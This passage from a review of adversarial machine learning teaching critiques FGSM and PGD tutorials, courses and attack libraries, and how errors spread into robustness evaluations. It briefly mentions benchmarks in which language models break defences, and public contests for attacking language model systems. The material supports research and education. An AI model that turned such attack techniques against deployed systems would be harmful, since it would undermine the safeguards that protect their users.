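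The explanations around the code also have flaws. Inkawhich describes the attacker's general aim as making the smallest change that works, a misconception that Biggio and Roli had criticised. FGSM itself doesn't look for the smallest change, because it always uses the full budget. Inkawhich also writes that accuracy reaches the level of guessing between ε = 0.25 and 0.3, but the printed accuracy at 0.3 is 14.1%, above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. An effective attack should push accuracy well below that level.

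The page recommends Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 NIPS competition, which includes the caution the page omits, but the report is a long research paper on a different subject.

Other machine-learning libraries, including TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore, also have official FGSM examples. MindSpore's *FGSM Network Adversarial Attack* refers readers to a separate security toolkit for other attacks and for robustness tests. In *Adversarial attacks with FGSM (Fast Gradient Sign Method)*, the commercial tutorial site PyImageSearch promises follow-up lessons on using FGSM in training to make a model more robust. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images had resisted FGSM but failed completely against PGD. A student who checked such a network with FGSM, the attack from the first lesson, would think the defence had worked almost perfectly.

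### Courses after 2018

Several courses went beyond FGSM. HdM Stuttgart's *Digital Attack* (2020) teaches FGSM and then PGD, and later chapters cover physical attacks, black-box attacks and a detector. *Our tutorial on Practical Adversarial Robustness at CVPR* (2021) announced lessons on using attacks in practice and defending against them, with code based on the Foolbox library.

PGD is easy to get slightly wrong on a slide. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-loss attack and regularized attack*, calls it the strongest first-order attack so far and gives the update

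$$x^{(k+1)}=P_{[0,1]}\big\{x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)};w))\big\}.$$

The function P keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but nothing keeps the image close to the original. η limits each step separately, so ten steps can change a pixel by 10η. A student who coded this formula and reported η as the budget would make a model look much less robust than it is. A 2024 University of Pennsylvania lecture includes a class question about whether the attacker may simply keep adding the gradient. The answer given is that the total change has to stay within its limit.

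By the 2020s, universities were teaching whole courses on the subject. The University of Idaho's *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) opens one of them with the panda image that a classifier labels a gibbon after FGSM alters it. Cambridge University Press describes *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* (2023) as the first textbook on adversarial learning. Its student projects cover attack and defence and get harder as the book goes on.

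The University of Cagliari offers an open course on machine-learning security and a series of online seminars. Its research group's software, SecML, also comes with lessons. One of them, *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, trains a support vector machine on only 100 digits to tell fives from nines, then attacks both its inputs and its training data. In his 2025 keynote, Biggio recommended the course and the seminars, and cited Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples as a sign of the field's growth. Much of the keynote is about evaluations that went wrong, including the PGD bug in widely used libraries and how to fix it. The last part covers attacks on language models and agents.

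Breaking defences is a separate skill from running a known attack. In the AutoAdvExBench tests of language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke most of the exercises from a self-study course but few defences in their original research code. Students may also struggle to move from tidy exercises to real code, although nobody tested them. Public contests on Gray Swan's platform offer practice in attacking full-scale language model systems, and beginners entered them alongside experts.

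### Did teaching change practice?

Several later lectures and lessons draw on Kolter and Mądry's tutorial. Besides Zhang's slides, Gu (2021), in *L4.2 Adversarial Robustness*, bases a course lecture on it and keeps its division into search, exact verification and convex relaxation. *Introduction to adversarial robustness* condenses the first chapter into a short lesson, and *Moving to neural networks* explains the third in Korean. The Pennsylvania lecture credits the tutorial for its slides on PGD, MIT lecture notes recommend it as further reading, and Sharan (2025) adapted its pig example for the first lecture of a machine-learning course. The tutorial was still in use seven years after it appeared, but these few examples can't show how many courses use it.

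Popularity and prizes show that people valued a library or paper, but they are even less informative about whether it improved how people tested their models. Carlini's 2017 slides report more than 1,300 stars, 300 copies and 40 contributors for what appears to be the attack library CleverHans. Biggio and Roli's survey won a best paper award and a medal in 2021.

Pintor and colleagues found a bug in four attack libraries, which is the clearest evidence that shared code can spread a mistake. Anyone who ran the affected PGD code could get the wrong score without making a mistake of their own. It is plausible, but not established, that tutorials spread mistakes too. Kolter and Mądry write in their notes that it is common to mix some unaltered images into adversarial training because this slightly improves ordinary accuracy. DEEPSEC's faulty copy of Mądry and colleagues' defence also mixed in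 unaltered images, but there is no evidence of where its developers got the idea.

It is just as hard to tell where good practice came from. The main tutorials appeared while adaptive attacks were becoming a normal part of testing, but so did the retests and the 2019 checklist, and reviewers may also have become stricter. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the new tests reused an earlier adaptive attack unchanged, which could be because researchers copied from examples or because they were short of time.
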